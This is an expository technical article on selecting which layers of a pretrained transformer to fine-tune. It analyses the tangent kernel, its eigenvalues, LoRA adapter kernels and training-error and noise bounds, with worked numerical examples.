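# Choosing which layers of a pretrained model to fine-tune: kernel spectra, selection criteria and generalisation

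## Fine-tuning, frozen layers and the tangent kernel

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset and trains it further on a narrower task, often with only a few thousand labelled examples. The earlier stage, pretraining, takes a lot of computation and is usually done once. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and an engineer can keep some layers fixed while training the others. The result depends on which layers are trained. The tangent kernel offers one way to reason about that choice before fine-tuning begins. It is a table that records, for every pair of examples, how much a training step on one would change the network's output on the other.

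A transformer with twelve layers can be fine-tuned to read a film review and output a single number, positive for a favourable review and negative for a hostile one. This is about the size of RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights that researchers often use for such experiments. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word's vector separately. In the standard design, each layer has six weight matrices, or modules: the query, key, value and output projections of attention, and two matrices in the feed-forward part. Above the twelfth layer is the head, a small linear output layer that turns the last vector into the number. The head is new, because pretraining taught the network about words but did not train it to judge films.

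Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Linear probing trains only the head and freezes the other weights, leaving them at their pretrained values. Other choices train a different subset of the weights, such as the last two layers, the first layer, or the query projections of layers 3 and 7.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each pretrained matrix W and adds to it a product of two thin matrices, giving W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank of the update and α is a constant. For a 768-by-768 matrix and r = 8, A and B together hold 12,288 trainable numbers, against 589,824 in W. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the adapted network initially computes exactly what the pretrained one did. Someone still has to choose which layers and modules get an adapter. *LoRA* adapts only attention matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters. According to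 *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the common practice now is to adapt every layer.

### The size of the choice, and what depends on it

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as choosing a subset S of the layers, then minimising the loss on the new data over the weights in S, with all other weights fixed. A network of L layers has 2^L such subsets, which is 4,096 for the twelve-layer classifier and about 268 million for the 28-layer language model adapted in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026). That paper fixes the number of trained layers at eight, which still leaves more than three million subsets. Nobody tries every subset, because each would need its own training run.

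The amount of computation needed for fine-tuning depends on which layers are trained as well as how many. Backpropagation carries the error signal down from the output and can stop at the lowest trainable layer. Zuo and colleagues point out that an unbroken run of frozen layers at the bottom needs no backward pass, and that its outputs can be reused in every later pass through the data if the inputs stay the same. Training layer 1 alone saves much less computation than its share of the weights would suggest, because the error signal must still pass through the eleven frozen layers above it.

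The choice of which layers to train also affects how well the network fits the new task. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019) tested this on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Training only the output and task-specific layers reached 64% of the quality of full fine-tuning on average, while training half the network came close to full quality. However, Lee and colleagues argue that when target data are scarce, full fine-tuning may needlessly change layers that already suited the new task, and so overfit; with plentiful data, training more layers should work better.

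Much of the evidence on retention, meaning how much of its earlier ability the network keeps, compares kinds of update rather than sets of layers. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained language models on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA in its usual low-rank settings learned clearly less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's performance elsewhere. In the RoBERTa experiments of *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less even where both methods reached equal accuracy on the task, which is evidence that it does not forget less simply because it learns less. With large learning rates, however, it could forget more. LoRA also had the lowest average forgetting in nine of the twelve settings of *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), which compared it with five other methods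 that train few parameters. On the choice of layers, Lee and colleagues prove a result for an idealised two-layer network. If the new data contain only a few directions that the old data lacked, training the first layer alone learns them and keeps everything else, whereas full fine-tuning also changes the last layer and does worse on inputs outside the span of the new training examples.

The habit of tuning only the last layers came from image recognition. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes the 2014 work of Donahue and colleagues as arguably the earliest case. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) found that the first two layers of an eight-layer network transferred almost perfectly to new classes, while later layers were more specific to the old ones. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard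 and Ruder, 2018) applied the same reasoning to text, unfreezing a language model one layer at a time from the top because the last layer holds the least general knowledge. However, the best networks in Yosinski and colleagues' experiments were those in which the copied layers were also trained further. The generality of early layers is a reason to expect that freezing them will do little harm, but not that it will help.

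### From gradients to a kernel

Let θ be the weights in the trainable set, θ_0 their pretrained values, and f(x; θ) the number the classifier outputs on review x. The frozen weights are constants in f.

Start with one review. The gradient of the output, g(x) = ∇f(x; θ_0), has one entry per trainable weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. Now take a second review x′ and form the inner product of the two gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up:

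k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The value k(x, x′) measures how much training on one review changes the output on the other. Suppose the classifier takes one small training step on x′ alone, where its output falls short of the label by r′. With learning rate η and half the squared error as the loss, the step changes the weights by η r′ g(x′). To first order, this changes the output on x by η r′ k(x, x′). If k is large and positive, the output on x moves strongly in the same direction as the output on x′. If k is zero, the output on x does not change to first order, and if k is negative, it moves in the opposite direction.

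Doing this for every pair among n training examples fills an n-by-n matrix K, the tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it for networks with random initial weights, and proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide the kernel stops changing during training. Pretrained transformers have finite width and are anything but random. Work on fine-tuning therefore computes the kernel at the actual pretrained weights, and Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, call this version the empirical NTK. (If the classifier has C outputs instead of one, each entry of K becomes a C-by-C block.)

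Unfreezing a layer adds one entry to every gradient vector g for each of that layer's weights, so K is the sum of one kernel per trainable layer. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so small changes in A have no effect on the output at first, and the initial kernel comes from the B matrices alone.

The kernel describes training exactly if the network is replaced by its linearised model, the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights:

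f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + g(x) · (θ − θ_0)

The linearised model is linear in the weights, though as a function of the review it can be as complicated as the original network. For linear probing it is exact, because the head computes a weighted sum of frozen features φ(x) plus a bias. The head's gradient is therefore φ(x) with a 1 appended, and the kernel is φ(x) · φ(x′) + 1. Once layers below the head also train, linearisation is in general only an approximation. It is good while the weights stay near θ_0, but real fine-tuning does not always follow the linearised model.

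### Kernel ridge regression

Fitting the linearised model is an old problem with a known answer. Write r for the vector of residual labels, that is, the true labels minus the pretrained outputs on the n training reviews. Look for the weight change δ = θ − θ_0 that minimises the sum of squared errors (r_i − g(x_i) · δ)² plus a penalty σ‖δ‖², where σ is a positive constant, the ridge. This is kernel ridge regression, and its prediction on a new review x is

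f(x; θ_0) + K(x, X)(K + σI)⁻¹ r

Here K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the n training reviews, and I is the identity matrix. The product (K + σI)⁻¹ r assigns a coefficient to each training review. The predicted change for x is the sum of its kernel values with those reviews, each multiplied by that review's coefficient. The choice of trainable weights affects this prediction only through the kernel values, so two trainable sets that give the same kernel values, from the same pretrained model, give the same predictions, even if they involve different layers. The ridge σ keeps the solution near the pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) relates σ loosely to training time, with a large σ corresponding to few steps of gradient descent.

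Rahimi Afzal and colleagues write the solution as K(x, X)(K + σI)⁻¹ y, using the labels y and adding no pretrained output. This is correct when the pretrained output is zero. Otherwise the formula predicts the change from that output, and y has to mean the residual labels r. Jacot and colleagues subtract the initial outputs explicitly in their solution, and *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (Deshpande, Achille and colleagues, 2021) does the same in its formula for the training loss. In a film classifier, r depends on the head's weights when fine-tuning starts. If they are zero, the classifier outputs zero for every review, so r equals y. Random weights give a different r. If linear probing has already trained the head, r contains only the remaining errors, which may be very different from the original labels.

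Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss on predicted probabilities, for which no such closed formula exists. The first training step still has the same structure, except that in Tomihari and Sato's version the label minus the predicted probability replaces r.

### Eigenvalues, and why a large one means fast learning

Two reviews and three trainable weights are enough to show what the eigenvalues do. Let the gradients be g(x_1) = (1, 1, 0) and g(x_2) = (0, 1, 1). Each has inner product 2 with itself and 1 with the other, so the kernel is

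| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 2 | 1 |
| x_2 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying most vectors by this matrix changes their direction. For example, (1, 0) becomes (2, 1). But (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), which is the same vector three times as long, and (1, −1) doesn't change. Vectors that keep their direction or only reverse it are called eigenvectors, and the factors that stretch them, here 3 and 1, are their eigenvalues. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of labels over the training examples. In one pattern here, both reviews move the same way, and in the other they move in opposite ways. Any pair of residual labels is a mixture of these two patterns.

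A tangent kernel is positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues are negative. For any vector a = (a_1, a_2), aᵀKa is the squared length of a_1 g(x_1) + a_2 g(x_2), which is at least zero. An eigenvalue can be zero. If both reviews had the gradient (1, 1, 0), every entry of K would be 2 and the eigenvalues would be 4 and 0. Any change to these three weights would then change both outputs by the same amount, at least in the linearised model.

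Each small training step replaces the residual r with r − ηKr, which multiplies the part of r along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. With η = 0.1, the factors are 0.7 for the shared pattern and 0.9 for the opposed one, so after ten steps about 3% of the shared pattern and about 35% of the opposed one remain to be learned. The shared pattern is learned faster because the middle weight affects both reviews. When both outputs should rise, the two examples push that weight in the same direction and their contributions add. When one output should rise and the other fall, the contributions cancel, and only the other two weights change.

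Ridge regression fits the patterns just as unequally. It fits a fraction λ/(λ + σ) of each pattern. With σ = 1, that is three quarters of the shared pattern and half of the opposed one, so residual labels of (1, 0) give fitted changes of 0.625 and 0.125.

As the steps become very small, the decay becomes exponential, in proportion to e^(−ηλt) after time t. Jacot and colleagues derived this law and used it to argue for stopping training early, before the network fits the slow patterns, which they expected to be typically noisier. For a very wide network and 512 images of handwritten digits, they found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern was almost constant across the images, so such a network learns to shift all its outputs up or down together roughly forty times faster than it learns any distinction between digits. When they set a target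 that differed from the initial output only along the second pattern, wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. Narrow ones appeared to converge faster than predicted, perhaps because their kernels grew during training. Multiplying a kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it, so if unfreezing a layer merely doubled every eigenvalue, the effect under gradient descent would be the same as doubling the learning rate.

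## How adding layers changes the kernel's eigenvalues

Unfreezing a layer lengthens every gradient vector, which makes the tangent kernel a sum with one term per trainable layer. Write g_l(x) for the block of g(x) that belongs to layer l. Then

K = Σ_l S_l, where S_l has the entries g_l(x_i) · g_l(x_j)

and the sum runs over the trainable layers. S_l is the layer kernel, the tangent kernel the network would have if layer l alone were trainable. It does not depend on which other layers train, because unfreezing a layer moves no weights. For the twelve-layer film classifier, twelve layer kernels (plus one for the head) are therefore enough to work out the initial kernel of all 4,096 subsets by addition.

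Adding the layers' kernels does not generally add their eigenvalues. In the earlier example with two reviews and three weights, the gradients were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose each weight sits in a different layer. The first layer's kernel has a single nonzero entry, a 1 for the first review with itself. The third layer's kernel also has a single 1, for the second review with itself, and the middle layer's kernel has a 1 in all four entries. The largest eigenvalues of the first, middle and third layers' kernels are 1, 2 and 1, and their other eigenvalues are zero. The sum of the three kernels has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Its largest eigenvalue is less than 4, the sum of the layers' largest eigenvalues, because those eigenvalues have different eigenvectors.

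The trace, which is the sum of a kernel's diagonal entries and of its eigenvalues, does add exactly (1 + 1 + 2 = 3 + 1). For a layer's kernel, it equals the sum of the squared lengths of that layer's gradients over the training examples. Adding a layer therefore increases the sum of the eigenvalues by an amount that depends only on that layer's gradients. How the increase is distributed among the eigenvalues depends on the existing kernel.

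### No eigenvalue can fall

A layer kernel S is positive semidefinite, like any tangent kernel, so adding it to K cannot lower vᵀKv for any vector v. The largest eigenvalue of K is the largest value that vᵀKv takes over vectors of length 1. If vᵀKv rises or stays put for every v, its maximum cannot fall. A similar argument covers the other eigenvalues. The i-th largest eigenvalue is the highest floor that vᵀKv can keep over all the unit vectors of some i-dimensional space, and adding S cannot lower a floor. Weyl's inequality, a standard result on sums of symmetric matrices, gives a limit on the other side as well:

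λ_i(K) ≤ λ_i(K + S) ≤ λ_i(K) + λ_1(S)

When the eigenvalues are sorted by size, each one under full fine-tuning is therefore at least as large as the corresponding one for any choice of fewer layers. Some patterns can still take longer to learn, because the learning rate may have to be lowered. If it exceeds 2/λ_1, each step overshoots so far that the residual along the leading pattern grows. Adding a layer that doubles λ_1 but leaves the small eigenvalues unchanged halves the largest safe learning rate. At that rate, the patterns with small eigenvalues take twice as many steps to learn as they did at the previous maximum.

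### Strong directions and weak ones

This example again uses two reviews, with the shared pattern u_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and the opposed pattern u_2 = (1, −1)/√2 now scaled to length 1. The layers already trainable give the base kernel K an eigenvalue of 4 on u_1 and 0.1 on u_2. There are two candidate layers to add. The first has kernel S_1, which adds 4 to the eigenvalue on u_1, and the second has kernel S_2, which adds 1 to the eigenvalue on u_2.

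| Kernel | First row | Second row | Eigenvalue on u_1 | Eigenvalue on u_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2.05, 1.95 | 1.95, 2.05 | 4 | 0.1 |
| S_1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 |
| S_2 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| K + S_1 | 4.05, 3.95 | 3.95, 4.05 | 8 | 0.1 |
| K + S_2 | 2.55, 1.45 | 1.45, 2.55 | 4 | 1.1 |

S_1 has four times the trace of S_2. It doubles the speed at which the network learns a pattern it already learned quickly, and doesn't affect the slow pattern. S_2 makes the network learn the slow pattern eleven times faster. It also leaves the safe learning rate at 0.5, while S_1 cuts it to 0.25. Which candidate reduces the error more depends on the labels, but ranking layers by gradient size, or by the largest eigenvalue after the addition, would always put S_1 first.

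Real layer kernels will rarely share the base kernel's eigenvectors exactly. A third candidate, with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, affects only the first review. Its trace is 1, like that of S_2. Adding it to K gives eigenvalues of about 4.56 and 0.54, so a little more than half of the added trace goes to the larger eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector also rotates towards the first review, from (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.79, 0.61). To first order, adding a candidate S raises the i-th eigenvalue by u_iᵀSu_i, where u_i is the i-th eigenvector of K. This is 0.5 for both eigenvalues here, and the rotation of the eigenvectors accounts for the difference between this estimate and the actual increases.

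### A relative bound, and where it fails

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the change as a proportion of each eigenvalue:

(1 − η) λ_i(K) ≤ λ_i(K + S) ≤ (1 + η) λ_i(K)

Here η is the norm, or largest eigenvalue, of K^(−1/2) S K^(−1/2), not the learning rate. This matrix is the candidate's kernel S with each direction rescaled by the strength K already has there. The proof uses the identity K + S = K^(1/2) (I + K^(−1/2) S K^(−1/2)) K^(1/2). The matrix in the middle lies between (1 − η)I and (1 + η)I, so K + S lies between (1 − η)K and (1 + η)K. Each eigenvalue of K + S therefore lies between (1 − η) and (1 + η) times the corresponding eigenvalue of K.

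The lower bound could be tighter. S is positive semidefinite, so the middle matrix is at least I, and the factor on the left could be 1 instead of 1 − η. This is Weyl's result again, and it is stronger whenever η > 0.

For the two candidates above, η is 4/4 = 1 for S_1 and 1/0.1 = 10 for S_2. With S_2, the relative bound places the top eigenvalue between −36 and 44. The actual value is 4, and Weyl's inequality already places it between 4 and 5. For the second eigenvalue, the upper limit of 1.1 is exact, but the lower limit is −0.9. The bound is more useful with S_1, limiting the weak eigenvalue to at most 0.2, compared with 4.1 from Weyl's inequality. The relative bound therefore works best when a candidate adds to each direction in proportion to its existing eigenvalue. It is least informative about the layer that changes a weak direction most, which may be the layer most worth adding.

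Weak directions are normal in practice. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report that the smallest eigenvalue of their kernels was almost always close to zero. For an adapter on the last layer's key projection in RoBERTa-base, across five random draws of 32 examples, the largest eigenvalue was between 0.0024 and 0.0035, and the smallest was between about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A candidate that added 10⁻⁵ along the weakest direction would have an η of at least 5 for the draw with the highest of these smallest eigenvalues, and more than 3,000 for the draw with the lowest. If K has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, K^(−1/2) does not exist and the bound does not apply.

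Replacing K with K + σI throughout avoids these very large values, because the ridge term σI keeps every eigenvalue away from zero. The same proof then bounds λ_i + σ. With σ = 1, the two candidates have η = 0.8 and η ≈ 0.91, which are much closer together than without the ridge, though the lower bound is still weaker than Weyl's.

Monotonicity is also a useful check on published numbers. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed regularised condition numbers for LoRA on RoBERTa-base, again with 32 examples, and with σ = 0.0001. If the smallest eigenvalue stays near zero, the condition number is roughly λ_1/σ and cannot fall as layers are added, provided the examples and all initial weights stay the same. With adapters on the query and value projections, the condition number rises as expected on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), from 5,195 for the first layer to 6,413 with the last layer added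 and 6,792 with the sixth added as well. On IMDb (full-length film reviews), it rises from 179 to 5,899 and then drops to 1,277. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, it falls at both steps, from 11,618 to 7,503 overall.

For a fixed sample and fixed initial weights, the drop on IMDb could occur only if the smallest eigenvalue rose to at least 0.00036, more than three times the ridge. That is hard to reconcile with a value near zero. More likely, the random starting values of the head or the adapters differed between runs, in which case the figures would reflect those differences as well as the choice of layers.

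### What makes a layer kernel large

The gradient for a single weight matrix has a simple form. Let a(x) be the vector that enters module W, and let δ(x) be the rate at which the network's output changes with each number that leaves it. Backpropagation computes δ. The gradient with respect to W is the table of all products of an entry of δ with an entry of a, and the inner product of two such tables factorises:

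S(x, x′) = (a(x) · a(x′)) × (δ(x) · δ(x′))

Two reviews therefore have a large kernel value in this module only if their inputs to the module are similar and the rest of the network also responds to them similarly. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Lou, Mingard and colleagues, 2022) uses this factorisation for fully connected networks. In a transformer, each word has its own a and δ, and the kernel value is the sum of such products over all pairs of words, one from each review.

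Setting x′ = x gives the diagonal entry, ‖a‖²‖δ‖². If the module has d_in inputs of typical size p and d_out outputs with typical sensitivity q, the entry is about d_in × d_out × p² × q². Since d_in × d_out is the number of weights in the module, the size of its kernel depends on how many weights it has, how large its input activations are and how strong the backpropagated signal is.

The third depends on the head, because the signal starts there. Doubling the head's weights doubles every δ and quadruples every layer kernel below it, but doesn't change the head's own kernel, which depends only on the features. If the head starts at zero, all the kernels below it are zero at the first step. The balance between the head and the layers below it therefore depends partly on how the head is initialised.

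John Schulman based an argument on the first factor in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Since the kernel consists of dot products of gradients, the layers with the most parameters will typically influence it most. In a standard transformer layer, each of the two feed-forward matrices has four times as many weights as an attention projection, so the feed-forward part holds about two thirds of the layer's matrix weights. Adapters on attention alone would then leave out most of the full kernel. Schulman offers this as one possible explanation for why attention-only LoRA learned more slowly in the post's experiments.

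The argument holds on average, but it assumes that activations and backpropagated signals are of similar size everywhere, and they can differ greatly. In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the average squared gradient that an adapter on each of the 252 attention and feed-forward matrices in the language model Qwen3-8B would receive at the start of training. On one instruction dataset, the feed-forward down-projection in layer 6 accounted for 15% to 18% of the total over the course of training, and for more than 73% of the total among down-projections. All the down-projections in that model have the same number of weights, so parameter count cannot explain the peak. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to an input concentrated in a few channels (the second factor) coinciding with a large error signal (the third). Their measure uses gradients of the loss,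 so it also reflects how wrong the model is on each example, and it describes the kernel's diagonal rather than its eigenvectors.

The condition numbers above suggest the same on a smaller scale. Adapters on the key projections of three layers have half as many weights as adapters on the query and value projections of the same layers. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found condition numbers 3 to 133 times lower for the key projections, depending on the task. Halving the number of weights does not explain this gap, even allowing for differences between runs.

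### The kernel of a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter's initial kernel comes only from the gradient with respect to B, because B starts at zero and this makes the gradient with respect to A zero. If s is the scale α/r and G(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the full matrix W, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to B is sG(x)Aᵀ. Each entry of the adapter's kernel is therefore s² times the inner product of G(x)Aᵀ and G(x′)Aᵀ. Multiplying by the random matrix Aᵀ reduces each gradient's input dimension from d_in to r.

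In the standard set-up, A's entries are independent and uniform between −1/√d_in and 1/√d_in. Each has mean zero and variance 1/(3d_in), so the average of AᵀA over random draws is r/(3d_in) times the identity matrix. Zhang and colleagues prove this in order to compute average squared gradients, and the same step gives the whole expected kernel:

average adapter kernel = (s²r / 3d_in) × kernel of the full module

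On average, an adapter keeps the eigenvectors of its module's kernel and multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor. With r = 8 and α = 8, this factor is 1/288 for a module with 768 inputs and 1/1,152 for one with 3,072.

Adapters shrink some modules' kernels more than others, so kernel size no longer follows parameter count. A full module's kernel grows with d_in × d_out. An adapter's kernel is divided by d_in, so with equal activations and signals it grows only with the number of outputs. In RoBERTa-base, the feed-forward up-projection (768 inputs, 3,072 outputs) and down-projection (3,072 inputs, 768 outputs) have the same number of weights, but the up-projection would get an adapter kernel four times as large. Across a whole layer, the feed-forward part's share of the trace falls from about 67% under full fine-tuning to about 56% with an adapter on every matrix. This makes the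 dominance of the down-projection in Qwen3-8B more striking, because it leads even after division by its large input dimension.

With a single random draw of A, for one adapter of rank 8 and a gradient from a single word, a diagonal entry typically differs from its expected value by about 50%. These deviations tend to average out when summed over many adapters, each with its own random A. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) bounded the difference between LoRA's kernel and that of full fine-tuning. Schulman relies on this result, and adds that the match holds only when the adapters cover the layers that contain most of the parameters. With adapters on two or three modules, there is less reason to expect a close match even to the full kernel of those modules.

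Kernel size also matters less under Adam, the kind of optimiser most people use for fine-tuning, than under plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a module with small gradients still moves. For example, Thinking Machines found that learning curves at the start of training were practically the same at every rank, even though s²r in the formula above equals α²/r, so raising the rank should shrink the kernel and slow early learning.

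### Measured kernels

The direct comparisons of kernels from different trainable sets mostly predate 2025 and used small models or networks with random weights. *RoCoFT* (Kowsher, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the fine-tuning case. It computed RoBERTa-base's tangent kernel from one row of each adapted weight matrix, from one column of each, and from all weights. The one-row version trains about 83,000 of the model's 125 million weights. After each kernel was scaled to the same total size, the one-row and one-column kernels differed from the full kernel by 5% to 15% on most of thirteen tasks, and by nearly 20% on the worst, with 16 examples per class. LoRA's kernel was about as close to the full one.

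The factorisation explains why so few weights can be enough. One row of a matrix keeps the whole activation similarity a(x) · a(x′) and replaces δ(x) · δ(x′) with the product of a single pair of entries. One column does the reverse. Summing over dozens of matrices averages out much of the resulting error. All of these kernels include every layer, however, so the comparison shows that the weights within a matrix are largely redundant, but not that one layer can replace another.

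The overall difference between two kernels can also be small when the weak directions change a lot. In the two-review example, tripling the weak eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.3 changes the kernel by only 5% on this measure. This may partly explain why similar kernels did not always classify equally well. Kowsher and colleagues fitted a classifier using only the kernel values. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the one-row kernel reached 88.5% accuracy and the full kernel 88.3%. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, the two kernels differed by 7% with 16 examples per class, but with 64 the one-row kernel scored 72.2% and the full kernel 79.2%.

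A later paper by the same first author, *SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2026), reports that blocks of rows or columns cut from RoBERTa-base's pretrained weight matrices have nearly identical eigenvalue spectra. Equal weight spectra do not imply equal tangent kernels, because a tangent kernel depends on activations and backpropagated signals.

The comparison between training the last layer and training all layers goes back to *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019), which studied very wide networks with random weights and inputs of 128 values, each 1 or −1. For such inputs, the eigenvectors are known in advance. Each is a product of k of the input values, and k, the degree, is a measure of its complexity. The kernel for the last layer and the kernel for all layers share these eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues add, as they do for S_1 and S_2.

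Yang and Salman compared how much of a kernel's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, belongs to polynomials of each degree. Adding the other layers to the last-layer kernel lowered no eigenvalue, but it usually reduced the share of the trace on degrees 0 and 1 and raised it on higher degrees. When they trained networks to fit polynomials of various degrees, training the last layer alone was meaningfully better only for a constant target. They call the share of the trace an imperfect indicator, since for some networks the last-layer kernel had the larger share on targets where training all layers did at least as well. These networks had random features, whereas pretraining may already allow the last layer to fit complex patterns.

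Lou and colleagues measured each layer's alignment with the labels by comparing its kernel with the matrix of label products, after centring both and dividing each by its norm. Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue whose eigenvector is the label pattern. Like the trace, the numerator of the full kernel's alignment is exactly the sum of the layers' numerators. For a residual r, the first training step moves the outputs towards the labels in proportion to rᵀKr, which is the sum of rᵀS_l r over the trainable layers. With r = (1, −1) in the worked example, the base kernel contributes 0.2, S_1 contributes nothing and S_2 contributes 2.

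In fully connected networks trained from scratch on small images, alignment rose mostly in the first few passes through the data. It ended highest in a hidden layer and tended to be lowest in the first and last layers. Lou and colleagues explain this peak using the two factors of the layer kernel. In a deep random network with L layers, activation similarities lose detail with depth, at a rate of l⁻² at layer l, while backpropagated signals lose detail with distance from the output, at a rate of (L/l)⁻³. The two losses balance where l is proportional to L^(3/5), and the measured peaks in networks of different depths matched this scaling well, although the constant of proportionality varied with the learning rate. The peak was in the early layers of the fully connected networks, in the middle of the image network VGG19 and close to the last layer of ResNet18, so these results don't identify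 a layer number that could carry over to a pretrained transformer.

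## What the spectrum says about training error and test error

Kernel ridge regression fits a fraction λ/(λ + σ) of the residual labels along each eigenvector and leaves the other σ/(λ + σ) unfitted. The training error follows directly. On the n training examples the fitted change is K(K + σI)⁻¹r, so the part of r that remains is

r − K(K + σI)⁻¹r = σ(K + σI)⁻¹r

The eigenvectors u_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the squared length of this vector is the sum of its squared components:

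training error = Σ_i (σ/(λ_i + σ))² (u_i · r)²

This is the summed squared error, and dividing it by n gives the mean. Each term is the product of a factor from the kernel and a factor from the labels, (u_i · r)². The label factors add up to ‖r‖² whichever layers are trained. A trainable set therefore reaches a low training error by having large eigenvalues on the eigenvectors where the label components are large, as *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) points out.

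### A bound that ignores the labels

Without the labels, only the extremes are available. The kernel factor is smallest for the largest eigenvalue λ_1 and largest for the smallest eigenvalue λ_n, which gives

(σ‖r‖/(σ + λ_1))² ≤ training error ≤ (σ‖r‖/(σ + λ_n))²

This is Theorem 5 of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, who use it to connect the spectrum with the results of fine-tuning. Their proof starts from the mean squared error but drops a factor of 1/n, so the bound holds for the sum of squared errors. The theorem bounds training error, not test error, because every quantity in it comes from the training examples.

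The bound is also very wide. Labels along the leading eigenvector reach the lower limit and labels along the last eigenvector reach the upper one, so nobody can tighten either limit without looking at the labels. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower is the square of the regularised condition number, which is about 27 million for the condition number of 5,195 on SST-2. When the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the upper limit is roughly ‖r‖², the error before any training, so the bound allows anything from an almost perfect fit to almost no improvement.

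The two candidate layers from the earlier example show how much depends on the labels. S_1 strengthens the shared pattern and S_2 the opposed one. With σ = 0.1 and a pretrained output of zero, the training errors are:

| Kernel | Eigenvalues (shared, opposed) | Labels (1, 1) | Labels (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4 and 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.5 |
| K + S_1 | 8 and 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| K + S_2 | 4 and 1.1 | 0.0012 | 0.014 |

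S_1 is the better layer to add if both reviews are favourable, but S_2 is better if one is favourable and the other hostile. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so no score computed from eigenvalues alone can identify the better layer in both. Whatever the labels, the regularised condition number ranks S_2 first (3.4 with S_2, 20.5 for the base and 40.5 with S_1), and the largest eigenvalue ranks S_1 first.

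Adding a layer can raise the training error slightly. The third candidate from the earlier example, with a single 1 in the top left corner, raises both eigenvalues. For labels (1, 1) it also raises the training error, from 0.0012 to 0.0017, because the leading eigenvector rotates away from the labels. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus the penalty σ‖δ‖², and that total falls from 0.0488 to 0.0471. Adding a layer cannot raise this total, because training can always leave the new weights unchanged.

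Rahimi Afzal and colleagues go beyond the theorem by proposing the condition number as a predictor of evaluation loss and accuracy. Their comparison of trainable sets gives little support for this. On Yelp, a dataset of restaurant and business reviews, four choices of layers and modules had condition numbers between 39 and 4,167, but each had an evaluation loss of 0.2596 or 0.2597. They reply that σ should change with the kind and number of trained parameters, so a fair comparison keeps the trainable set fixed and varies the task. The correlation is much better across tasks, but it shows which tasks are hard for a given set of layers. Choosing layers requires comparing sets on one task, as the selection algorithm they build on the theorem does.

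### Noise in the labels

Real labels contain mistakes and accidents, and a kernel with large eigenvalues everywhere fits those too. Suppose the labels are a true signal s plus independent noise with variance ν on each example. The expected squared error of the fit, measured against the true signal on the same reviews, splits into two sums:

Σ_i (σ/(λ_i + σ))² (u_i · s)² + ν Σ_i (λ_i/(λ_i + σ))²

The left-hand sum is the bias, the signal that the fit misses. The right-hand sum is the variance, the noise that it picks up. Statisticians call this a fixed-design calculation because the inputs stay the same and only the noise changes. For a true signal of (1, 1), a noise variance of 0.25 and σ = 0.1:

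| Kernel | Bias | Variance | Total error | Expected training error on the noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.0012 | 0.300 | 0.302 | 0.064 |
| K + S_1 | 0.0003 | 0.306 | 0.307 | 0.063 |
| K + S_2 | 0.0012 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.003 |

S_2 fits the noisy labels about twenty times better than the others but has by far the worst true error, because it speeds up learning along the opposed pattern, where this task has only noise. If the true signal were (1, −1), the total errors would be 0.80 for the base, 0.81 with S_1 and 0.46 with S_2. With these eigenvalues, adding S_2 reduces the true error when the squared signal along the opposed pattern exceeds about 2.4 times the noise variance.

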